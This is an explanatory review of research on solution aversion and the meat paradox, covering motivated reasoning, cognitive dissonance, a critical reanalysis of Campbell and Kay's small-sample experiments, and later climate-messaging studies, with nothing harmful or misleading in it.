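# Solution aversion and the meat paradox: how remedies shape factual beliefs, and what this predicts for judgments about AI minds

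## Factual beliefs, remedies and motivated reasoning

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem, or to rate it as less severe, because the remedy linked to it is unwelcome. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that it partly explains why American conservatives are more sceptical than liberals about environmental science. On their account, people often resist the policy attached to a problem and may be much less bothered by the problem itself.

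The meat paradox is the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. One way to resolve it is to withdraw moral concern from animals and deny that they can suffer (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*). Psychologists study that denial through mind attribution, the degree to which a person judges that a being has mental capacities such as pain, fear or planning. Mind denial is lowered mind attribution that serves to make using the being easier to accept.

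Researchers in both fields suspect that people's answers to a factual question, such as whether the climate is warming or whether a cow can suffer, depend partly on what they would have to do if the answer were yes.

### The price of a cure

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, illustrated solution aversion with a medical example in a column printed in the Bangor Daily News. A patient who hears that a serious illness requires a year of gruelling treatment may question the diagnosis and insist on a second opinion. If a pill would cure the same illness, the patient may just take it. This is puzzling because how gruelling a treatment is gives no evidence about whether the patient is ill, unless the doctor's choice of treatment is itself a clue. Troy Campbell made the same point about public policy in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), saying that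 logically, a proposed solution should not influence belief in the problem.

A simple decision rule shows where the price does belong. It is worth acting when

p × H × r > C

where p is the credence that the problem is real (the probability a person gives to it), H is the harm if it is real, r is the share of that harm the remedy removes, and C is the remedy's cost.

Suppose the patient's credence in the diagnosis, p, is 0.4, the illness would take away 100 weeks of healthy life, and either treatment would prevent half of that loss. The expected benefit of treatment is 0.4 × 100 × 0.5, or 20 weeks. The patient should therefore take the pill if its side effects are as bad as losing one week, but decline the gruelling year of treatment if it is as bad as losing 30. The greater burden rightly reverses the decision, while p stays at 0.4.

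Even asking for a second opinion before accepting a burdensome treatment can be sensible, so it is not in itself a sign of bias. Treatment is worthwhile once the patient's credence exceeds C / (H × r), which is 0.02 for the pill and 0.6 for the gruelling year. Hardly any new test would push the patient's credence below 0.02, so a second opinion is nearly useless for the pill, but it could easily change the decision about the gruelling year. With these numbers, a free and infallible second test is worth 0.6 weeks to the patient offered the pill and 8 weeks to the patient offered the gruelling year.

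The bias occurs when C influences p. A patient would show it if they heard about the gruelling year and, with no new medical information, came to think the illness less likely. C can influence H in the same way, when people concede that a problem exists but play down how bad it is. A biased p also distorts every other decision about the same illness. A patient who has lowered their credence to 0.01 will turn down even the pill if one comes on the market, because its expected benefit seems to be half a week and its burden is one week. At the undistorted credence of 0.4, the pill would be worth a net 19 weeks.

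### How wishes get into beliefs

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to think longer and more carefully. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and search memory for facts and rules that support it. They don't notice that the search is one-sided, so they keep what Kunda, following earlier authors, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

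Kunda put equal weight on the limits of motivated reasoning. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer. In one experiment she reviews, researchers led introverts and extraverts to think extraversion was an advantage. Both groups then saw themselves as more extraverted, but the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. In another, heavy caffeine consumers read a study linking caffeine to disease. They judged its methods to be weaker than less threatened readers did, though they could still tell its strong points from its weak ones. If solution aversion works like this, an unwelcome remedy should slightly lower people's confidence that a problem is real, but should seldom lead people who believe in the problem to deny it.

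People's wishes can also affect how much evidence they demand. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992 with a sham medical test. The psychologist Dan Gilbert describes it in a passage reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Subjects put saliva on a strip of paper to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Subjects hoping for green waited a lot longer before accepting the result. In a companion experiment, subjects turned over cards carrying damning information about a student's intelligence, and they went through more cards when they liked him.

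These results fit the story of the patient and the second opinion, but they leave another explanation open. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that a dire diagnosis is usually rare, so a patient may doubt it because it is improbable. Subjects may have doubted the saliva strip for the same reason if they thought the deficiency was uncommon. In Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot's own experiment, the welcome and unwelcome outcomes were equally likely. Eighty-four participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. They earned money for correct judgments. Whatever they answered, they also gained a bonus if they were in the type of factory they had "invested" in and lost points if they were in the other type. Misreporting their judgment could not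 earn them more, yet they mistook 31% of the factories that lost them points for the bonus type and only 25% of the bonus factories for the losing type. They also looked at fewer items before reaching the welcome conclusion. A second sample of 92 people showed the same pattern.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, wrote the leak down as a formula. Participants identified patterns on a screen, and one type of pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in later experiments, a loss of money. Let p be the credence an unbiased person would have that the threatening pattern is the one on the screen. In the model, the belief a person settles on is

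p − (σ × q × Z) / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is its probability once the threatening pattern has appeared, and σ is the person's sensitivity to anxiety. M is the prize for a correct answer, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. Z does not affect which pattern is on the screen, so an accurate observer would ignore it.

The experiments supported the central prediction. Across the first four, with 1,114 participants, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones, and the gap was wider when the patterns were harder to read. The predictions about the size of losses and prizes had less support. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but had no reliable effect on their errors. Larger prizes for accuracy helped only in the fourth experiment, where participants had no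 time limit and trying harder improved their answers. Accuracy thus depended on whether there was a threat but hardly on its size, which is a reason not to assume that a remedy twice as burdensome will produce twice the disbelief.

Laboratory evidence for wishful thinking is also less consistent than these two papers suggest. Engelmann and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which it did not appear, and they did not find it in their own fifth experiment when the stakes were gains. Fear can have the opposite effect. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, a later study built on the factory game, people who felt threatened accepted bad news on weaker evidence than a control group did.

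Participants in these experiments dreaded the bad state itself (the deficiency, the wrong factory or the shock), and no remedy was involved. In solution aversion, by contrast, people accept or could accept the bad news itself but balk at what it would commit them to. Campbell's explanation was that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

### Cognitive dissonance

Psychologists studying the meat paradox usually start from a different theory, cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with their conduct, and they try to reduce it. In Festinger's best-known experiment, with Merrill Carlsmith, subjects did a boring task and then told someone it was great fun. They later rated the task 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who had not had to praise it gave an average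 of −0.45. The subjects could not take back what they had said, so they changed their attitude to the task.

Later researchers narrowed dissonance theory, and by the time Kunda reviewed it, most held that dissonance arises only when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, so that the act reflects on them. She concluded that dissonance is a case of motivated reasoning in which people want to conclude that they are not fools. The two theories then fit together because dissonance gives people a motive, and they act on it through the one-sided search of memory.

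The evidence for the role of free choice has since weakened. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the standard test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. At most sites, two groups of students wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most of them opposed. One group was reminded that they were free to refuse, and the other was just told to write the essay. A third group wrote about something neutral. Students who had argued for higher fees were less hostile to them afterwards than the neutral group, but the reminder made no significant difference.

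Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the first of these results tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. The support is weak, because students who think up arguments for higher fees may simply find some of them persuasive. The failure to find an effect of free choice is a problem for any account of the meat paradox that relies on people's sense of having chosen to eat meat.

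### A policy to come and a meal already eaten

The two findings differ in what threatens the person. In solution aversion, the threat is usually a policy that someone else may impose, such as a regulation or a tax, which could bring future costs or offend the person's political values. The person who doubts the problem need not have done anything wrong. In the meat paradox, the threat comes from the person's own present conduct. If cows suffer as people do, people who eat beef have been taking part in harm and continue to do so.

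The decision rule includes only future consequences, so it fits the first case better than the second. Suppose someone invents a perfect substitute for beef at the same price. C drops to almost nothing, which removes any forward-looking reason to resist the conclusion that cattle suffer. But a lifelong beef eater who accepts that conclusion must also accept what it implies about the beef they have already eaten. Dissonance theory therefore allows mind denial to persist after changing one's habits becomes easy, whereas solution aversion should fade once a painless remedy is available.

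Real cases can mix the two. A commuter who doubts climate science may both dislike the prospect of a fuel tax and feel uneasy about driving, and a meat eater may face a proposed tax on meat.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the experiments on both subjects compare average ratings between groups. Researchers express the gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If one group rates a problem's seriousness at 4.6 on average and another at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.4. A d of around 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. Groups that differ by a d of 0.5 still overlap heavily. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group will give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 64% of the time.

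A very large effect size (d) from a small study is a warning sign. Vaidis and colleagues cite estimates of 0.43 and 0.30 for the typical effect size in social psychology. The 1983 experiment they set out to repeat had ten people in each group and a d of 2.40.

A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. A correlation does not show which thing causes the other. If people who eat more meat attribute less mind to cows, eating meat may have lowered their estimate of cows' minds, or a low estimate may have made it easier to eat meat.

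Comparisons between political groups pose a similar difficulty, which Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call observational equivalence in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. What people want to be true is mostly also what they already believe, so either one could explain why they reject a piece of evidence. A difference in belief between conservatives and liberals is therefore poor evidence of motivation on its own. Experimenters can get better evidence by assigning the remedy at random and testing whether it changes belief more in one group than in the other (an interaction between group and condition).

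Suppose opponents of regulation rate a problem at 3.0 out of 7 when the proposed remedy is regulation and 4.5 when it is new technology, while supporters rate it at 5.5 with either remedy. The remedy shifts opponents' ratings by 1.5 points and supporters' ratings by zero, and the interaction is the difference between those shifts. Prior beliefs about the problem cannot produce this interaction on their own, because participants were randomly assigned to read about one remedy or the other. The interaction can still be misleading if one group starts near the top of the scale, because supporters who already rate the problem at 6.8 have almost no room to go higher, however much they like the remedy.

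## The first solution aversion experiments, on climate change, air pollution and crime

Campbell and Kay tested solution aversion in one survey and three experiments. The survey and two of the experiments dealt with environmental problems, which they expected Republicans to doubt. The other experiment dealt with violent break-ins, where they expected the doubt to come from people who favour gun control.

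The idea was not entirely new. In Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014), Campbell explained that it "puts a label and framework around a concept" that motivated reasoning theory had already suggested. He thought the paper contributed by drawing earlier work together and running controlled tests in several domains. The idea therefore had some plausibility beforehand, but experiments were needed to establish whether changing the remedy changes belief, and by how much.

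### The survey

In Study 1, which was correlational, Campbell and Kay measured the views of 189 participants without trying to change them. Duke University contrasted solution aversion with a rival explanation of Republican scepticism, that Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they fear climate change itself.

The result is a correlation, so it does not show what causes what. Disliking carbon taxes may lead people to doubt that the planet is warming, but people who already doubt it also have good reason to dislike the taxes. The news people choose could also produce both attitudes.

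### One warming estimate and two speeches

In Study 2, Campbell and Kay held the scientific claim fixed and varied the remedy. Republicans and Democrats read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had reported that humans would cause world temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. According to Taylor (2015), in *What Would Change Conservative Minds about Climate Change?*, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to read quotations from one of two speeches, both written by the researchers. Both speakers cited the IPCC statement and said that the United States could help stop climate change. One wanted the country to lead the world in green technology and profit from it, while the other wanted it to lead the world in restrictive emissions policies.

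Participants then answered questions about how much temperatures would rise, whether humans were contributing and whether humans could fix the problem. The speech made no difference to Democrats' answers. Republicans were much more willing to accept the science if they had read about green technology.

News coverage gives different figures for the size of this shift because outlets picked different results from the paper. Duke University and VICE News reported that 55% of Republicans agreed with the IPCC after the green technology speech and 22% after the regulation speech. Sunstein put the figures at 64% and 17% in *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014). The paper also contains a third pair, 68% and 33%. All three pairs are correct, but they measure different things.

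| What a Republican had to believe to count | Green technology speech | Regulation speech | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures will rise at least as much as the IPCC statement said | 55% | 22% | 32 |
| Climate change is real and humans are causing it | 68% | 33% | 35 |
| Climate change is real, humans are causing it and humans can fix it | 64% | 17% | 47 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded percentages.)

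The 55% and 22% are the right figures for agreement with the temperature estimate, but they depend on a cut-off. A Republican who expected slightly less warming than the IPCC counted as disagreeing, just like one who expected none. The 68% and 33% are the best guide to whether the remedy affected belief in the problem, because they cover the two claims most people mean by accepting climate science.

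Sunstein presented the 64% and 17% as agreement with the IPCC, but they also reflect the belief that humans can fix the problem, which was not part of the IPCC statement. In the decision rule, that belief concerns r, the share of the harm that a remedy would remove. A Republican could accept the whole IPCC statement and still fall outside the 17% because he doubted that emissions limits would work. Someone who had just read about limits as the answer had good reason to have them in mind. The widest of the three gaps is therefore the weakest evidence that people deny facts when they dislike a policy.

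Campbell and Kay used the shift to answer a popular explanation of conservative doubt, that conservatives generally distrust science. Because participants were assigned at random, such distrust should have lowered belief in warming about equally after either speech, so it cannot alone explain why belief depended on the speech. In the conclusion that Taylor quotes, Campbell and Kay attribute scepticism partly to what the remedies imply for people's values, "rather than just simply a blanket tendency" to dislike science or deny catastrophe.

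This argument is sound, but distrust could still be part of the explanation. Sunstein reports that about 80% of Democrats agreed after either speech. By his figures, the gap between the parties was 63 points after the regulation speech and 16 points after the green technology speech. Taken at face value, these figures mean that proposing green technology instead of regulation removed about three quarters of the partisan gap, and something else accounts for the rest.

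Study 2 had no group that read the IPCC statement without a remedy, so its results don't show whether the regulation speech lowered Republicans' belief, the green technology speech raised it, or both. Only the lowering is solution aversion in the strict sense. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) later named the raising effect "solution attraction".

The speeches also differed in ways besides how much government they called for. One promised profit and national leadership in an industry, while the other offered leadership in restrictions. A Republican might have responded to the regulation, the lack of profit, the gloomier tone or the impression that the speaker was a Democrat. An experimenter could isolate the effect of regulation by promising the same profit in both speeches and changing only whether the government compels anyone to act.

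Neither speech offered Democrats a remedy they would hate, so their steadiness does not show that they judge climate science without regard to remedies. Campbell made this point to VICE News, saying that the green technology plan still served a goal Democrats cared about and that most of them accept some free-market ideas. A fair test would have paired warming with a remedy that many Democrats oppose.

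### Forty Republicans

The main finding of Study 2 is based on 40 Republicans, although Sunstein wrote that "a large number of participants" took part and called the result powerful evidence. Groups of 22 for green technology and 18 for regulation reproduce the published percentages and test statistics. With those sizes, the 68% is 15 of 22 people and the 33% is 6 of 18.

Campbell and Kay compared the groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the speech had no effect. Altogether 21 of the 40 Republicans, or 52.5%, believed that climate change was real and human-caused. With no effect of the speech, one would expect 11.55 believers among the 22 and 9.45 among the 18. The actual counts differ from these by 3.45 in each group, and the counts of non-believers differ from their expected values by the same amount. Squaring each difference,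 dividing by the expected count and adding up the four results gives

χ² = 3.45²/11.55 + 3.45²/9.45 + 3.45²/10.45 + 3.45²/8.55 = 4.82

If the speech had no effect, chance would produce a value at least this large about 2.8% of the time. This probability is the p-value, usually written p = .028 (unrelated to the credence p). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

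If one of the 15 believers in the green technology group had answered differently, the percentages would be 64 and 33, χ² would fall to 3.64 and the p-value would rise to about .06, so the result would no longer count as significant. The temperature result also depends on one answer. Its 55% and 22% correspond to 12 people out of 22 and 4 out of 18, with a p-value of .038, and one changed answer among the 12 raises that to .07.

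The choice of test also matters. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method often used with small counts, gives a p-value of about .055 for both results, even with nobody's answer changed. The difference between 64% and 17% is much less sensitive to individual answers. Four people in the green technology group would have to change theirs before the chi-squared result lost significance. But this measure combines belief in the problem with confidence that humans can solve it. With these group sizes, also requiring people to believe that humans can fix the problem removes one of the 15 believers in the green technology group and three of the six in the regulation group, and those four people account for the extra width of the gap.

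The .05 threshold is arbitrary, and a result with a p-value of .06 instead of .03 is still evidence. A range of plausible values conveys the uncertainty better. For the belief that climate change is real and human-caused, the observed gap is 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 64, so the choice of remedy could be a minor influence on Republican opinion or account for most of it. Having three measures does little to narrow this range, because the same 40 people supplied all of them.

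Experiments with small groups also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 20 people per group, an experiment comparing average ratings has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true effect size d is about 0.9. If d were 0.43, one of the estimates of a typical effect that Vaidis and colleagues cite, the experiment would reach significance about one time in four, and only when chance had pushed the observed d up to at least 0.64, the smallest value that is significant with so few people. A reader who saw only the significant results would overestimate the effect by at least half. The 68% and 33% correspond to a d of roughly 0.8, so a true effect of half that size would be unsurprising.

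### Air pollution, with Republicans only

Comparing Republicans with Democrats doesn't show why the remedy matters to Republicans. Besides any views about markets, members of a party share a political identity, trusted leaders and a taste in news. Taylor mentions several theories that rely on these other features. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies science communication, argues that people resist facts to affirm their membership of groups they care about. The political scientist John Zaller argues that people change their opinions when leaders they respect tell them to. Either process could produce the result of Study 2 if Republicans took the regulation speech to be the kind of thing Democrats say.

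In Study 3, Campbell and Kay therefore recruited only Republicans, 120 of them, and measured how strongly each believed in free markets. Participants read a warning from the American Lung Association about air pollution that damages the lungs, along with a remedy that either suited free-market principles or did not. Strong supporters of free markets were more willing to accept the warning when the remedy suited their principles, while other Republicans gave similar answers with either remedy.

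One would expect this pattern if the conflict between remedy and values causes the effect. Campbell drew that conclusion firmly, telling VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership". Study 3 supports him against the simplest version of the group explanation, in which all Republicans reject whatever sounds like the Democrats' plan. It also extends the finding to a problem that the parties have fought over less than climate change.

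But Campbell and Kay could randomly assign only the remedy, not belief in free markets, and Republicans who believe strongly in free markets probably differ from other Republicans in other ways. They may follow politics more closely, feel more attached to the party or recognise more quickly which policies belong to which side, and any of these could make them more sensitive to the remedy. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need to measure both party attachment and belief in markets and test which predicts the shift.

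The key comparison also used only part of the sample of 120. If half of the participants counted as strong free-market supporters, and half of those supporters read each remedy, the comparison was between two groups of about 30. An experiment of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.74 or larger.

Aaron Kay told Duke University that people become more likely to deny a problem as its solution becomes more threatening to them. Study 3 supports one version of this claim, because the remedy had a larger effect on people whose values it offended more. No experiment in the paper tested the other version, that a harsher remedy produces more denial in the same kind of person. A test would compare responses to, say, a mild, a moderate and a severe regulation. Engelmann and colleagues found that the size of a threatened loss hardly affected people's errors,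 which is a reason to treat the two versions separately.

### Break-ins and gun control

If solution aversion is a general tendency, people on the left should also show it when they object to the remedy. Study 4 tested this with 198 participants, although Duke University gives 188 as the largest sample in the three experiments. The participants read about violence by home intruders. One article described gun control as a way to reduce the violence, and the other said gun control would increase it, which made looser gun laws the remedy.

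Participants who supported gun control rated the problem's severity at 0.21 on average when the remedy was tighter gun laws and at −0.55 when it was looser laws. The ratings of gun-rights supporters did not shift. Campbell and Kay concluded that people with liberal views on guns also doubt problems whose remedies they dislike, which counts against the idea that motivated doubt is peculiar to conservatives.

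Reports of this result vary in the same way as reports of Study 2. According to Duke University, gun-control supporters played down how frequent violent break-ins are, while Sunstein wrote that liberals expressed less concern about them. Frequency can be checked against police records, whereas concern is an attitude. Campbell and Kay measured severity, which lies somewhere between the two. In the decision rule, it is closer to H, the harm, than to p, the credence that the problem exists. After reading an article that used break-ins to argue for more guns, a gun-control supporter could call the problem less severe without changing their estimate of how many break-ins occur or how many people they injure. Their answer might be a judgment about political priorities. Asking for the number of violent break-ins in a year, with a reward for accuracy, would leave less room for this.

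In Study 2, both speakers cited the same estimate of warming and differed about what to do. In Study 4, the articles also disagreed about the violence itself, with one claiming that gun control increases it and the other that gun control reduces it. The two groups therefore read different information about how this kind of crime works, and some of the change in their ratings may be a response to that information rather than to the remedy. A reader who already believed that gun control saves lives might also have found the whole article against it unconvincing, including its account of how bad the problem is, without any wish to avoid the remedy.

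Gun-rights supporters provide a partial check. They read the same two articles and did not shift, so one article was not simply more alarming than the other to everyone. But solution aversion predicts that they should have played down the violence when they read about tighter gun laws, because they dislike that remedy. The Democrats in Study 2, by contrast, had no unwelcome remedy to react to. Perhaps gun-rights supporters already had firm views about home invasion, a common reason for owning a gun, and a short article could not change them. If so, solution aversion has a limit that the theory would need to specify in advance, because otherwise it could explain either a shift or no shift.

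An experiment on the same subject could avoid most of these problems. All participants would read the same account of violent break-ins, which would include statistics but not mention guns. Each participant would then read about one of two proposals, such as subsidised alarms or looser gun laws, with both claiming to prevent the same number of attacks. They would estimate how common the attacks were before rating how serious they found them. If the two groups' estimates differed, the difference would be much harder to explain by what people had learned from their reading.

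### The participants and the world outside

Campbell and Kay recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan had argued that Mechanical Turk samples are invalid for studying how people's politics affects their reasoning about disputed facts. He gave three reasons. The conservatives who do this kind of work, especially the men, may be unlike other conservatives. Many workers have taken the same psychological tests repeatedly and discussed the answers with each other. Some workers also falsely claim to live in the United States.

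These objections are not equally strong here. Familiarity with the answers spoils tests of reasoning ability, but Campbell and Kay asked for opinions about the climate and crime, so there were no set answers to learn. Foreign workers posing as Americans would mostly add noise. They have less reason to react to an American policy dispute along party lines, so their presence should shrink the differences between the groups rather than create them. The doubt about conservatives is more serious, and Campbell and Kay discussed the problem of such samples among their own limitations. Random assignment makes the comparison between speeches fair for the 40 Republicans who took part, but it doesn't make them typical of Republicans in general.

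Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner compared the personalities and values behind political ideology in three samples, one of them from Mechanical Turk. Reassuringly, they found the same divisions between liberals and conservatives in all three, with small differences in strength. The main exception was that liberals on Mechanical Turk held more typically liberal values than liberals in representative samples. This is more of a concern for Campbell and Kay's Study 4 than for their Study 2, because if the gun-control supporters in Study 4 were unusually committed, the shift in their ratings may overstate how ordinary supporters would react.

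Kahan told VICE News that the study was "a very solid piece of research", but that researchers now needed to do field studies to find out which laboratory effects occur in the real world. His example of successful communication was Palm Beach County, Florida, where a sceptical board of commissioners agreed to move roads that often flooded. Advocates had talked about how the flooding affected local people and avoided the national argument over climate change. The case suggests that people will sometimes adopt a remedy without settling the dispute about the problem. It doesn't test solution aversion, though, because agreeing to move the roads doesn't show whether the commissioners' beliefs about the climate changed.

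The journalist Chris Mooney, quoted in Physics Today, warned against assuming that praise for clean energy as a free-market solution would depolarise the climate debate. His caution makes sense because Republicans who read the green technology speech had presumably been hearing about carbon taxes for years, and one speech about profits did not take those taxes off the political agenda. If their doubts came from dread of regulation, most of the cause remained when they answered the questions. The speech may have worked by changing what they were thinking about at the time, in which case the effect could fade within days. It would also be weaker where opponents brought up the taxes again.

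According to Duke University, Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. Replication research suggests how much larger the samples might need to be. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, including the one that published Campbell and Kay's paper. They found a significant result in the original direction for 49% of papers, both overall and in psychology. The median correlation in psychology fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications, roughly equivalent to d falling from 0.6 to 0.2.

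These figures are a base rate and don't measure the merits of Campbell and Kay's experiments. Tyner and colleagues also stress that a failed replication does not prove the original claim wrong. Still, small samples and borderline p-values give little reason to expect Study 2 to do better than average. Expressed as a correlation, the link between the speech and Republicans' belief in human-caused climate change was about 0.35. If it shrank by the same proportion as the median effect in psychology, it would be about 0.13. An 80% chance of detecting a link that small would require around 450 Republicans, more than eleven times as many as took part.

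## Later tests of whether unwelcome policies lower belief in a problem

There appears to be no large, direct replication of Campbell and Kay's Study 2, the experiment with the two climate speeches. Later researchers have mostly tested related ideas, such as whether people play down a pandemic when the remedy is regulation, or whether a more attractive case for climate policy persuades sceptics. Many measured support for policies but not whether belief in the problem changed. This limits what their results can show about solution aversion, which concerns belief in the problem rather than opposition to the remedy.

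### The nearest thing to a replication

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for persuading people about climate change on 13,544 Americans. In a registered report, the journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect their data, so it publishes disappointing results too. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay co-authored the paper, as did the people who devised several other well-known messages, so Campbell and Kay's free-market approach was probably one of the ten.

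Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally, and Voelkel and colleagues note that this is inconsistent with theories that a message works by suiting a particular audience. No message increased donations to environmental causes. In Study 2, by contrast, the choice of speech shifted Republicans' belief in human-caused climate change by 35 points and did not change Democrats' belief. A message with that effect would have stood out in a large sample, even allowing for different ways of scoring the answers.

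The megastudy gives evidence on whether a welcome remedy raises belief in a problem, but little on whether an unwelcome one lowers it, so it is not a strict test of solution aversion. Its messages were meant to persuade, and a speech praising restrictions would be a poor way to persuade Republicans.

In related work, Feinberg and Willer (2011) reported that dire warnings about climate change reduced scepticism when they presented the problem as solvable and increased it when they presented the problem as unsolvable. Both effects appeared only among people who strongly believed that the world is just. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) described the original studies as underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 participants. Before their megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues had repeated three highly cited strategies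 in five studies with a total of 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone.

### Regulation and markets in the pandemic

The closest extension to a new problem is *Not My Pandemic* (2021), an experiment on COVID-19 with 438 Americans. The researchers drew participants' attention to either government regulation or market-oriented solutions. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the focus was on regulation. When it was on market solutions, liberals were less likely to support Emergency Use Authorization of vaccines, which lets American regulators allow a vaccine into use before full approval.

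Only the conservatives' result is solution aversion. They judged COVID-19 to be less serious when the remedy was one that many of them disliked. If they had just been inferring the severity of the disease from the remedy, heavy restrictions would more naturally have led them to judge it more serious. The liberals turned against a remedy, which they could do while thinking COVID-19 as dangerous as ever. Someone wary of markets may have trusted a vaccine less after reading about the role of private companies. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two sides deny problems in the same way.

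An experiment with 438 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects of this kind. Suppose half the participants were conservative and half of each political group read about each remedy. Each of the four cells would then have about 110 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a shift among conservatives if d is about 0.38. To have the same chance of detecting a larger shift among conservatives than among liberals, the experiment would need a difference between the two shifts of about 0.54. As with Study 2, a significant result would exaggerate the effect if the true effect were small.

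### New reasons for the same policy

*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested whether advertising climate policy by its side benefits increases support for it, which seems a natural approach if dread of regulation feeds doubt about climate change. In two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans, participants read a text that justified climate policy as a way to reduce climate risks, create green jobs and new technology, build communities or improve public health. The researchers then measured support for government policy, intentions to act personally and willingness to take part as a citizen.

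The justification made no reliable difference to any of these, overall or among sceptics. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the larger estimates were negative, meaning that they responded less favourably to the alternative justifications than to the ordinary one, but these estimates were not statistically significant. One reason Bernauer and McGrath give is that Americans have already heard so many arguments about climate policy that one more paragraph has little effect.

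The failure of Bernauer and McGrath's green jobs text is discouraging because the text resembles Campbell and Kay's green technology speech. But the speech offered Republicans a different remedy, whereas the jobs text offered a different reason for limiting emissions. Participants who feared regulation had just as much cause to fear it after reading about jobs. Bernauer and McGrath also used belief in the seriousness of climate change to group participants, not as an outcome, so their null result concerns policy support and personal action.

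Their data show that belief in a problem and support for policies to address it can be only loosely related. A considerable share of the people who did not think climate change was a serious problem still supported government action on it. Evidently, they had not needed to deny the problem to feel comfortable with the policy, or to accept the problem before supporting the policy.

McCright and colleagues (2016) measured whether belief in climate change shifted when climate action was presented as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty of stewardship, or a benefit to public health. Some participants also saw a message denying human-caused climate change. The four positive presentations had little or no effect on belief, while the denial message lowered it, especially among conservatives.

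The conservatives' stronger response could mean that they were looking for a reason to disbelieve, but it could equally reflect whom they trust, or doubts that many of them already had and the message confirmed. The denial message worked by making claims about the climate, which a speech about regulation does not make. The experiment shows that a short text can lower conservatives' belief in climate change, as solution aversion requires, but the text did not have to mention an unwelcome remedy to do so.

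### A remedy that conservatives might prefer

Solar geoengineering offers a better test because it is a different remedy, not just a different argument. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. People who resist climate science because they fear limits on industry should accept the science more readily once they hear that technology might help.

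Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, ran such an experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants judged the validity of a scientific study on climate change, which the researchers had put together from two real papers. The climate science was the same for everyone, but some participants also read a fictional newspaper article about geoengineering. Those who learned about geoengineering were less polarised over whether the climate study was valid. (Kahan's group compares people by their cultural values, such as how much they prize individual freedom or equality, and not only by party.)

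This is the best evidence since Campbell and Kay that a remedy can affect how people judge climate science, and the samples were far larger. The outcome measure also suits the hypothesis, since whether a study is valid is a question about evidence. Smaller polarisation is ambiguous, though, because the two camps can move closer if doubters accept more or if believers accept less, and only the first would fit the hypothesis. In an earlier version of the paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012), people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate risks than a control group. This is some evidence against the second explanation, since believers losing interest would have lowered the average.

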